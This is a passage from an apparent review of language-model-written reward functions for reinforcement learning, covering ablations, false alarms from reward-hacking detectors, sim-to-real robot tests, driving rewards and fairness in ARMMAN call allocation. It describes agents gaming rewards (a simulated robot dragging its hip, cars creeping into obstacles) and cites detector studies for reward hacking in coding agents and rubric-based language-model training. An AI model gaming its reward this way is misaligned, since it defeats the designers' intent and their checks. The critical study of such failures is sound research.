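Refinement gave Haiku more attempts, more training episodes and more information, and any of these could have produced the gain. Extra training explains little of it on DoorKey, where agents trained on Haiku's first rewards for 4,500 episodes, as many as the whole refinement process used, still succeeded only 57.9 percent of the time. On KeyCorridor, the same extra training raised success from 31.2 to 54.8 percent, about two-fifths of the way to the 86.7 percent reached with refinement.

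The prompts for revision also contained a standing list of common failures, whether or not a warning had appeared. The list told Haiku to avoid per-step bonuses, to check the meaning of the action numbers and not to make bonuses too small. Wang and colleagues removed the warnings and then the list as well:

| What Haiku received with the measurements | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
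| Nothing else | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for 19 of the 29 points gained on DoorKey and 59 of the 75 on KeyCorridor. The further gains from the warnings, 10 and 16 points, are not statistically significant. Almost all of the 10 points come from a single DoorKey run, which succeeded 1 percent of the time without warnings and 100 percent with them.

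Most of the gain therefore seems to come from advice about failures the researchers already knew about. Such advice prevents those failures but does not detect new ones.

In a stricter comparison, the language model had the same list and a full description of the interface from the start. Wang and colleagues repeated this with two stronger models:

| Language model | DoorKey-8×8, first reward → refined | KeyCorridor, first reward → refined |
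| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained significant after correction for six tests. This is only weak evidence that refinement doesn't help, because the experiment was too small to detect some useful effects. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. When only four runs change, the lowest p-value the test can give is $2/2^4 = 0.125$, or 0.75 after correction, so the result could not have been significant however large the improvements were.

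A simpler loop with no warnings did just as well. It generated two rewards with Haiku, kept the one with the better success and return, had Haiku revise it twice and trained on the best. Using four calls to the language model and 4,500 episodes, the same as the diagnostic loop, it reached 98.4 percent on DoorKey and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 percent for the diagnostic loop. These differences aren't significant either, but they give no reason to think that a diagnosis adds much to measuring success, at least on tasks where success is this easy to measure.

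### False alarms

A detector can also do harm if it leads the language model to change a reward that was working. Wang and colleagues removed one warning at a time and ran each version three times:

| Version of the loop | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All warnings | 93% | 71% |
| No reward-hacking warning | 95% | 100% |
| No weak-shaping warning | 64% | 100% |
| No plateau warning | 97% | 18% |

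They take the rise from 71 to 100 percent on KeyCorridor as a sign that false alarms about reward hacking had been spoiling good rewards. This is plausible, but the last row casts doubt on it. The plateau warning needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never appear in test runs of 500. Removing it therefore changed nothing about the loop, yet the success rate fell from 71 to 18 percent. If two versions of the same loop can differ by 53 points, a rise of 29 points in three runs is very weak evidence that false alarms were the problem.

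Another experiment suggests the opposite. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold for the reward-hacking warning from 0.5 to 1.0, which should reduce false alarms, the success rate on KeyCorridor fell from 53 to 48 percent. When they lowered it to 0.3, the rate was 74 percent. These are averages of at most five runs each, and the runs vary just as widely.

The false alarms are much clearer in locomotion. Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, earn reward for moving forward and have no test for success. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, while the average reward was around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

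It is less clear how much this hurt performance. HalfCheetah averaged 2,040 after refinement and 2,190 with Haiku's first reward, while Hopper averaged 525 after refinement and 485 with the first reward. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Hopper mostly needed more training, since it reached 882 with its ordinary reward after 1,600 episodes.

Wang and colleagues then switched off the reward-hacking warning for locomotion. The new check compares the second half of a test run with the first, and warns if the return has dropped by more than 10 percent or changed by less than 5 percent. This ended the false alarms without clearly improving the results. It also left reward hacking undetected, because an agent that gets better at exploiting its reward has a rising return, which the new check treats as healthy.

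### Testing a reward on a weak agent

Even with a good measure of success, a loop can misjudge a reward if the agent it tests is not yet skilled enough. On KeyCorridor, refinement led to 40 percent success when test runs lasted 500 episodes and 100 percent when they lasted 800, though each result again comes from only three runs.

Wu and colleagues studied this problem in their cabinet-opening task by briefly training copies of the same agent on three candidate rewards, here called A, B and C. They repeated each comparison several times and counted it as reliable if the same candidate won at least 75 percent of the repeats with a lead that was clearly above 0.01. The table gives the most frequent winner and how often it won:

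| Training before the comparison | Trials of 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 steps | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 steps | B, 100% | C, 50% | C, 100%, reliable | C, 100%, reliable |
| 1,500 steps | B, 75%, reliable | B, 100%, reliable | C, 50% | C, 100%, reliable |
| 2,000 steps | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

After 500 steps of training, no comparison between the candidates was reliable, and their scores were nearly identical in the shorter trials. A design loop that chose a candidate at this point would have picked A, which never came first again.

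Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough, but the table supports only part of this. After 1,500 training steps, B won every trial of 100 steps and C won every trial of 400, and both results counted as reliable. Repeating a short trial can therefore produce a consistent result that a longer trial would reverse. After 2,000 training steps, the longest the agent had trained, none of the comparisons counted as reliable.

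The short warm-up on an easy reward, which raised the final score on this task, also raised the best score that agents reached along the way. Wu and colleagues report these averages over eight runs:

| Training schedule | Best score | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
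| Short warm-up on an easy reward, then the strict one | 0.389 | 0.163 |

The difference in best scores between the first and last rows could easily be chance ($p = 0.305$), since the warm-up scored higher in only five of the eight runs. Much of the difference also disappears when the first method gets the extra training. The final scores are better evidence for the warm-up. Agents trained on the strict reward alone sometimes learned to open the cabinet and then lost the ability, so a loop that recorded only their best scores would have overrated the reward.

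In a barely filtered set of rewards written by a language model, the warm-up raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639. In a more carefully selected set, it raised the best score only from 0.145 to 0.207.

A weak agent may also be unable to hack a reward. An agent that can't yet reach the cabinet can't discover a strange way of opening it, so an early test may approve a reward that a better agent would exploit. In the loop built by Wang and colleagues, test runs last 500 episodes and final training lasts 3,000, with no diagnosis afterwards.

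### Where the labels come from

Wang and colleagues don't report how often their reward-hacking warning was correct. Measuring this would require judging each agent without using the rule. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to collect such judgements on a larger scale in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and three environments designed to provoke hacking. Three experts, who mostly agreed with one another, labelled 2,156 episodes and classified 21.3 percent as reward hacking.

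Measured against these labels, a combination of six automatic detectors found 81.7 percent of the hacking episodes, and 78.4 percent of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 such episodes, the detectors would find 174 of the 213 cases of hacking and raise 48 false alarms. But the share of correct alarms depends on how common hacking is. If only 2 percent of episodes involved hacking and the detectors kept the same detection and false alarm rates, they would find 16 of the 20 cases in 1,000 episodes and raise about 60 false alarms. Only about one alarm in five would be correct, so a loop that revised its reward after every alarm would mostly be changing rewards that worked.

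Having experts label the study's other 13,091 episodes would have been too expensive, so Shihab and colleagues counted each one as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the experts' labels. Their figure of 23.7 percent hacking for the full collection therefore depends largely on the detectors' flags.

Most of what the individual detectors add comes from two that rely on outside information, in the form of a separate measure of the true objective. One checks for an unusual ratio between the reward and that measure, and the other checks for a falling correlation between them. Removing either lowers the combined F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.80 to about 0.76. Removing any one of the other four, which check for things like odd sequences of actions or impossible scores,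 lowers it by at most 0.013.

Someone has to define that objective first. Shihab and colleagues had five experts propose definitions and rate them over three rounds until they agreed. The objectives for the simulated robots included energy efficiency, so a robot that runs fast but wastes energy could count as hacking its reward, even if it would satisfy a designer who wanted speed.

In January 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma released a revised version with a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, and a different method. It changes details that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score depends on them. For instance, if a simulated runner exploits a bug in the physics, a slight change to the physics might ruin its score, while a runner with a sound gait should keep most of its score. This is a sensible test for exploits of that kind, but it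 probably wouldn't catch the CoastRunners boat, which would still score by circling if the water were slightly different. The revised version reports exactly the same accuracy on the same 2,156 episodes as the original did for its six detectors, which makes the figures hard to interpret because the two methods are different.

The drawer-opening experiments had better labels for one specific failure, because the researchers could settle every case from the simulator's record of the drawers with almost no effort. But they could only count a failure they had thought of in advance. Studies of language models often resort to human review. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a blinded audit by its authors, and in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked their detectors for coding agents against human judgements.

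### The cost of an independent signal

A design loop needs information about the agent's behaviour that doesn't come from the reward to detect reward hacking. In MiniGrid, the success rate provided that information, because the software registers when the agent reaches the goal. Locomotion had no such signal, so the loop could only raise false alarms or stop checking for hacking.

In a gridworld, obtaining the signal takes little computing or money. The test runs added at most 1,500 episodes to the 3,000 used for final training, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the language models for their comparison of Haiku, Opus 5 and DeepSeek cost $9.49 in total. Comparing rewards on copies of a partly trained agent takes more computing. For the cabinet, Wu and colleagues needed 29 minutes of computing for three candidates and 98 minutes for ten. At the time per candidate measured with ten, the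 80 candidates of one Eureka run would take about 13 hours. With ten candidates, the comparison identified the best one only half the time.

Human judgement takes the most time. If each expert spent a minute on each episode, three experts would need about 650 hours in total to label the 13,091 episodes that Shihab and colleagues checked only with their detectors.

Reviewing a small random sample of episodes takes much less time and is often sufficient. If an agent hacked its reward in 1 percent of episodes, the chance of seeing no case in 300 randomly chosen ones would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that visible hacking occurs less than 1 percent of the time. The review takes about five hours for one policy, or 400 hours for all 80 candidates in a search, so in practice designers can do it only for the finalists.

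The review also has to stay outside the loop, because a reviewer whose findings guide the search is no more independent of it than a fitness function. Designers who want human review to guide the search as well need a second reviewer, or at least a different set of checks, for the final policy.

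## Whether the gains hold on real robots and vehicles

Most tests of automated reward design are run only in simulation. Eureka's 29 tasks were all simulated, as were the 17 on which Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with its predecessors. A policy that does well in simulation can still fail on a real machine because the measure of success or the simulated physics is wrong. Hardware tests can reveal both problems, and they are fairly independent checks because the reward search has usually had no access to the real robot.

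### Errors in the measure and errors in the physics

Let $F_{\text{sim}}$ be a policy's fitness in the simulator, $F_{\text{real}}$ the same measure taken on the real machine, and $V$ how well the policy meets the intended objective. The gap between the simulated score and the intended result has two parts:

$$F_{\text{sim}} - V = (F_{\text{sim}} - F_{\text{real}}) + (F_{\text{real}} - V).$$

The first bracket is the simulator's error and the second is the measure's error. A search that keeps the policy with the highest $F_{\text{sim}}$ favours policies for which either error is large. In the earlier model of choosing the best of 80 candidates, the winner's expected true value was half its measured fitness. If the simulator adds a second independent error of the same size, the winner's measured fitness rises from 3.43 to 4.20, while its expected true value falls from 1.72 to 1.40, a third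 of the measured fitness.

The two errors can also depend on each other, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, found with a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They first had plain Eureka write a reward for running at 2 metres per second. GPT-4's final version was

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\lvert a_t - a_{t-1}\rvert - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert,$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $\omega$ the rotation of the body. In simulation, the robot averaged 1.83 metres per second while dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

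This failure required errors in both the reward and the simulator. The reward had no term for posture, so it didn't penalize dragging, and the simulated physics let a dragging robot run fast. The fitness function measured only speed, as $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ per step. The dragging gait ran at 1.83 metres per second, which scores about 0.89. A policy with a natural gait, trained on a different reward, ran at 1.70 metres per second in simulation, which scores about 0.70. A search guided by this measure would therefore select the dragging gait, which fails on the real robot.

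### Safety instructions and physics ranges in DrEureka

DrEureka adds two steps to Eureka. The first is a safety instruction in the prompt, which a person writes. For the running task, it explained that the policy would run on a real robot. It asked for a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4 then wrote a reward with five factors:

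$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|z-0.34|}\; e^{-5d}\; L\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Here $z$ is the height of the torso and $d$ measures how far it tilts. $L$ is 0 if any joint passes its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the factors multiply, the robot can't fully make up for bad posture with speed. If its torso hangs 14 centimetres too low, it loses half its total reward.

The five factors match the speed target and the four safety requirements one for one, so the person supplied the list and GPT-4 turned it into a formula. If the person forgets a hazard, the reward may well omit it too. For example, the hand-written reward for this robot penalises high torque and collisions, but the prompt didn't mention them and GPT-4's formula leaves them out.

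The reward also shares a fault with the published driving rewards, because it can rank an attempt that ends in failure above staying still. A robot that stands perfectly still earns $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ per step, and one that runs perfectly earns 1. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that runs perfectly for half of it and then falls collects 0.5 of the maximum, compared with 0.135 for standing still. Leaving aside its small penalties, the hand-written reward ranks the two the same way. Under either reward, a robot still has a reason to stay upright, because it earns nothing after a fall.

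The second step is domain randomization, which means varying the simulated physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact setting. DrEureka takes the policy from the first step, changes one physical parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still performs well. GPT-4 sees these limits and chooses which parameters to vary and how widely. One of its choices for the running task included these ranges:

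| Parameter | Values tried | Range the policy could handle | Range GPT-4 chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

When GPT-4 saw the names of the parameters but not the limits, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so jerkily on the real robot that they often tripped its motor protection.

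With the limits, GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges. Ma and colleagues trained policies on all of them and ran them all on the real robot, along a five-metre track:

| Reward | Simulated physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | ranges set by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
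| GPT-4, with safety instruction | ranges set by GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | ranges set by GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Written by people | ranges set by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the result for the best of the 16 policies, but they could identify it only by testing all of them on the robot. The average is a fairer comparison, and it still beats the human design. However, the physics ranges seem to account for most of that lead. With ranges set by people, the robot moved at 1.35 metres per second with GPT-4's reward and 1.32 with the hand-written one, a negligible difference given how much the results varied. So GPT-4's reward was about as good as the human one on real hardware, but the experiment doesn't show that it was better.

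Ma and colleagues didn't combine the reward that lacked a safety instruction with varied physics, so it's unclear whether varying the physics alone would have eliminated the dragging gait.

They also tested a robot hand that has to keep turning a cube for 20 seconds. The simulator sometimes measured absurdly high rotation speeds, so a reward proportional to speed would have paid for measurement errors. Ma and colleagues therefore asked for only about 0.25 radians per second. GPT-4's formula pays the speed itself up to that point, and beyond it

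$$0.25 + \left(1 - e^{0.25-\omega_z}\right),$$

where $\omega_z$ is the speed of rotation. This can never exceed 1.25, however extreme the reading.

On the real robot hand, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians on average, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The 16 DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians, but they dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20.

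### Later tests on arms, hands and legs

For Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, the reward is one part of a larger job. Their language-model agents also build the simulated task, choose the physics ranges and tune the training. People still supply the task description, the measure of success, recordings of the real robot and feedback on the ranges. The researchers tested four tasks with policies from four simulators, giving each policy ten trials on real robots. These are the results for two of the simulators:

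| Task | Isaac Lab, simulated | Isaac Lab, real | MJLab, simulated | MJLab, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cubes | 89% | 5 of 10 | 22% | 1 of 10 |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 94% | 6 of 10 | 12% | 0 of 10 |
| Lifting a box with two arms | 100% | 8 of 10 | 100% | 2 of 10 |
| Grasping with a robot hand | 97% | 9 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 10 |

Across the three better simulators, success fell from an average of 91 percent in simulation to 65 percent on the real robots (78 of 120 trials). The box task is the clearest sign of a simulator error. The MJLab policy lifted the box every time in simulation but only twice in ten real attempts, while the policies from the other three simulators each lifted it eight times. Li and colleagues attribute most of the MJLab failures to the agents' difficulty finding physics settings that gave stable control.

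A fall in the success rate is not necessarily reward hacking, since an arm trained to do what its designers wanted may still drop the box if its policy doesn't account correctly for friction. The results count only successes, so they don't show how many failures came from reward hacking and how many from such errors. Li and colleagues compared their rewards with those from Eureka and REvolve only in simulation, and they did not test a hand-written reward on the real robots.

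*MimicAgent* (Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to legged robots, in which a language model writes a reference motion and a formula designed by people rewards the robot for following it. The team tested five skills on a real four-legged robot with wheels, including trotting and walking on the front legs, with five trials each. The test was stricter than most, because a trial failed if any part of the robot touched the ground when it shouldn't have. The robot succeeded in 23 of 25 trials. In one failure it lost its balance on rough ground, and in the other a rear foot touched down too early.

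Even so, the fixed formula has a loophole because it measures the positions of the feet mainly relative to the body. For four aerial or spinning skills that the robot never learned, Nayak and colleagues calculated that a robot making the right leg movements without going anywhere would earn 96.5 to 99.3 percent of the maximum reward. If that robot earns 97 percent and one that falls earns nothing, attempting the full movement is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 97 percent of the time. Nayak and colleagues believe this loophole contributed to the failures, along with reference motions that were physically impossible.

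The researchers used Eureka as a baseline for seven skills in simulation, with similar computing time. Since no standard measure of success existed for the five wheeled skills, they wrote a fitness function for each by hand. In a survey of 57 people, videos of Eureka's policies matched the descriptions less well on most skills, though Eureka did clearly better on one. The Eureka policies were not ready to run on the real robot, so the hardware results do not include a comparison with Eureka.

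Training directly on real recordings avoids the simulator's errors but leaves those of the reward. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes robots that learned by imitation, with a vision-language model deciding how much weight each part of the data should get. These are the successes in 60 real trials per task:

| Task | Plain imitation | Weighted by a general-purpose model | Weighted by a specialised model |
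| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Putting a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Opening a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pulling a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The general-purpose model's scores raised success with the tissue from 8 to 95 percent but cut success with the drawer from 47 to 18 percent. A developer who tested only the tissue would have missed the drop. Imitation gives a policy less chance to find loopholes than reinforcement learning does, so these figures mainly show how accurate the scores were. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Lee and colleagues, a person's rewards still produced the best real-robot policies.

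Some papers use real robots only as a demonstration. *AURA* (2025) describes transferring selected policies to a 0.6-metre humanoid for qualitative testing. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) ran a trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2. Their search uses a video model to look for odd movements, such as a robot pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested generated rewards on real robot data without training a policy. People steered a robot through successful and failed attempts, and the rewards generated with the paper's method scored the successes higher about 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent without it. This is good evidence that the rewards can recognise successful attempts by human operators, but it can't show what a trained agent would do to raise its reward.

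### Comparisons with hand-written rewards

A fair comparison would give hand-written and automatically designed rewards the same training and the same list of safety requirements, then count unwanted behaviour separately from success. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, come close, though only in simulation. They trained a four-legged robot on several rewards, keeping the learning algorithm, network and physics ranges the same. One was the robot's standard hand-written reward, and another was code written by GPT-5.5. For a third, GPT-5.5 wrote requirements in temporal logic, and the researchers took the numerical values from recordings of expert policies. They dropped any requirement that the expert policies violated more than half the time.

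Each policy then had 20 trials at each of nine speeds, from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. When the rewards didn't prescribe a gait, policies trained with either GPT-5.5 version stayed upright and held the commanded speed throughout, while those trained with the hand-written reward missed the two highest speeds, which were slightly above the training range.

The machine-written rewards did better on this score. But at 0.3 metres per second, both GPT-5.5 policies made the robot move its legs far too fast, so its body bounced up and down. Atasever and colleagues call the motion "visibly unnatural and undesirable", although the robot passed the speed test every time. When they asked for specific gaits instead, the robot trained on GPT-5.5's code failed in every run at 1.9 metres per second and above. Even here, the rewards differed in their safety terms as well as their source.

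The choice of baseline also matters. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-written rewards led to high success on most of ten arm tasks, while hand-written rewards solved only a few. But the hand-written rewards depended only on distances, so they were much simpler than what an experienced designer would use. The real arm then followed paths recorded in simulation, so the experiment didn't test how the policy reacts when something goes wrong.

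*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes a better-matched test on hardware. Policies from a system called RoboCoach succeeded in 68 percent of trials on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51 percent for reference policies with the same budget. RoboCoach also changes the network, the training data and the learning schedule, so the gain can't be credited to its rewards.

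None of these experiments meets all the conditions on a real machine. DrEureka's running test compares its reward with a hand-written one under the same algorithm settings, but the two rewards have different safety terms, and the test measures only speed and distance. It is therefore still unknown whether machine-written rewards cause more or less reward hacking on real robots than hand-written ones.

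### Machine-written rewards for driving

The evidence for vehicles is weaker, and the results are worse. *DriveMind* (2025) compares 15 methods in one town of the CARLA simulator, with three training runs each. Cars trained on REvolve's rewards completed most of their routes but with "unpredictable safety trade-offs". Cars trained on one hand-tuned reward drove at moderate speed and had significant collisions. DriveMind's reward combines a vision-language model's judgements with separate safety rules. Its cars completed 98 percent of the route on average and almost never collided at any speed. The researchers had more reason to tune their own system than the baselines.

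*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930 for two methods in which a language model had written the reward code. The paper concludes that such code can't reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic. But a baseline outside that group had a collision rate of 0.817, so the problem isn't specific to machine-written rewards. The two methods' collision speeds were only about 0.5 kilometres per hour. The cars may have been creeping into obstacles because their rewards favoured it, which would be reward hacking, or they may not have learned to drive. The collision rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. These measures also don't cover traffic rules, so a car could run a red light without affecting any of them.

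In *LearningFlow* (2025), one language model plans the reward for a simulated car in CARLA and another writes it. At the start of training, the plan emphasised collision avoidance and kept the reward for progress small enough not to outweigh the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest the opposite order, because a large collision penalty early in training can teach a car to stay parked.

The plan is also too vague to ensure safety. Suppose the penalty for a crash is twice the reward for a completed trip, and a parked car gets zero. The reward for progress then doesn't overshadow the penalty, but driving still has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in three.

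The driving checks require a complete description of the reward, including its full formula. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) does not meet this requirement, because it lists the most common kinds of component in its 200 machine-written rewards for a racing game, such as avoiding collisions and moving up in the rankings, instead of printing the rewards themselves.

REvolve's published driving reward is detailed enough to check for a break-even crash rate. Its code limits the penalty at any step to 1 point, even for a crash, and a parked car receives that penalty at every step. A car therefore never scores worse than a parked one, however often it crashes, so the reward has no break-even crash rate. The intersection reward was stricter, tolerating a crash on one crossing in six.

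None of these driving results comes from a road. They also concern individual cars, so they provide no evidence about platoons, where vehicles follow one another closely and one vehicle's mistake can affect all those behind it. Testers would have to drive a car about 6,000 kilometres on roads without a crash to be 95 percent confident that it crashes less than once every 2,000 kilometres, which is roughly the drunk teenager's crash rate in the earlier comparison.

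## Whether a generated reward can settle competing goals

A test of a driving reward can at least count crashes, because nobody wants a car to crash. Systems that divide something scarce among people often have no such agreed test. Suppose keeping a traffic signal green for longer on a main road saves 50 drivers 10 seconds each but makes 5 drivers on a side road wait another 90 seconds each. A reward for reducing total waiting time favours the longer green, because it saves 500 seconds and adds 450. The drivers on the side road could reasonably object, even though the signal would be working as designed.

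Asking for a fair traffic signal wouldn't settle the conflict between goals either, because fairness can be measured in several ways. According to *FairSCOSCA* (2026), earlier work on fair signals has looked at how delays, green time and queue lengths are distributed. A signal that keeps all queues equally long can still make some drivers wait much longer than others.

In most robot tasks, the designers agree on what the robot should do, but here the people affected want different things. If two of them rank the possible policies differently, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that any reward is hackable relative to at least one of their rankings, unless it gives every policy the same return. Someone has to decide how much each interest counts, and when a language model writes the reward, that decision may be left to the model.

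### Rewards for a maternal-health programme

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of them to keep them listening, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call. ARMMAN already uses an algorithm to decide whom to call, with the aim of maximising total listening. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Google's language model Gemini Pro could change that aim on request, for example to favour older mothers.

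They model the programme as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each mother is an arm, as on a slot machine, and is either engaged (she listens to more than 30 seconds of a message) or not. The programme can make only a limited number of calls each week, and a call changes the probability that a mother will be engaged the following week. The bandit is "restless" because mothers' states also change when nobody calls them.

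Suppose there are two mothers, one call and one week to plan for:

| | Chance of being engaged without a call | With a call | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger mother | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Older mother | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

If the reward is 1 for each engaged mother, calling the younger one adds 0.3 to the expected reward and calling the older one adds 0.1, so the younger one gets the call. For the older mother to get it, the reward for her engagement must be more than three times the reward for the younger one's. Calling her instead lowers the expected number of engaged mothers from 1.3 to 1.1.

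An exact solution is impractical with thousands of mothers and many weeks. A common shortcut is to calculate each mother's Whittle index, roughly the value of calling her now, and call the mothers with the highest indices.

The design loop resembles Eureka's, but it has no fitness function:

1. Gemini receives the request and a list of the mothers' characteristics, such as age, income, education and phone ownership. It writes two reward functions as code.
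2. The system trains a policy on each reward in simulation.
3. It calculates what share of all engagement under each policy comes from each age, income and education group.
4. Gemini picks the reward whose shares best fit the request, and this reward becomes an example for the next round.

Behari and colleagues ran two rounds for each of 16 requests. They also wrote their own reward to capture the meaning of each request, but did not use it in generating Gemini's rewards. On a scale where random calling scores 0 and a policy trained on the researchers' reward scores 1, the existing reward averaged 0.57. Gemini's rewards averaged 0.87 without the feedback and 0.93 with it. The tests were all simulated, using behaviour estimated from anonymised data on 7,668 mothers.

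These scores measure how well a policy served the researchers' interpretation of a request, but other interpretations were possible. For the request to favour the oldest mothers, the researchers' reward gave an engaged mother in that group 21 times the weight of any other engaged mother. One of Gemini's first rewards gave her 1.7 times the weight, and one written after feedback only 1.2 times. In the two-mother example, the call would go to the older mother under the researchers' reward and to the younger one under both of Gemini's. The request didn't specify how strongly to favour the oldest mothers, so the researchers' figure was also a choice.

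Gemini also used characteristics that the researchers hadn't intended. Even after feedback, for 6 of the 16 requests, an average of fewer than half of the characteristics in its rewards appeared in the researchers' version. One request concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who used a husband's or family phone. In one first attempt, Gemini favoured mothers who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or took calls in the evening. Behari and colleagues conclude that ambiguous requests may need further human feedback.

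### Choosing among rewards with a social welfare function

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found two problems with letting Gemini choose the final reward. When a request named two groups, Gemini sometimes picked a reward that helped one group and harmed the other, although better candidates were available. When a request named only low-income mothers, the chosen reward reduced engagement among highly educated mothers, which the person making the request might never notice.

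In their system, Gemini still writes the candidates, 20 for each request, but a fixed rule chooses among them. The system first gives each candidate a score $s_i$ for each of the $l$ parts of the request. A social welfare function then combines the scores:

$$f_p = \left(\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The user chooses the rule, which depends on $p$. With $p = 1$, it picks the candidate with the highest sum of scores. As $p$ approaches 0, it picks the one with the highest product, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

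For example, suppose a request names two separate groups of 100 mothers, and the simulator predicts how many in each would be engaged:

| | Low-income group | Older group | Sum | Worse-off group | Smaller percentage gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing reward | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 | |
| Reward A | 36 | 70 | 106 | 36 | 20% |
| Reward B | 45 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 10% |

Option A has the higher sum, but B gives the worse-off group a better result. The minimum rule that Verma and colleagues use would still select A, because their simulation-based scores measure percentage improvement over the existing reward. The rule protects the group that gains least, even if that group was better off to begin with.

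Their main simulations had 2,100 mothers, 210 calls a week and a length of 12 weeks. The mothers' behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's data, but the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially, because real calls were too rare to estimate them well. These are the average changes in engagement for 12 requests that each named two groups:

| Who or what chose the reward | Sum of the two groups' changes | Smaller of the two changes | Sum, with broader groups |
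| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | +6.2% | −5.3% | −8.7% |
| Highest sum | +21.5% | +2.2% | −3.4% |
| Highest minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% | −0.4% |

When Gemini chose the reward, the less favoured of the two groups typically ended up worse off than under the existing reward. Both fixed rules avoided this, though the one meant to maximise the minimum did not raise it.

The last column defines the groups more broadly. For example, it counts the lowest three income brackets as "low income", while the other columns count only the lowest. With the broader definition, the groups lost engagement overall under every method. Whether the favoured mothers benefited therefore depends on how the groups are defined, which the requests didn't specify.

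Verma and colleagues also measured unintended shifts, meaning changes in who benefits along characteristics that the request didn't mention. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, grows with the amount of engagement that moves between, say, education levels and with how many levels it moves. This test included six requests that named only one group:

| Who or what chose the reward | Told to avoid unintended shifts? | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
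| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | no | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Gemini | yes, in the prompt | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Highest sum | no | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Highest sum | yes, as extra scores | +15.4% | 0.099 |

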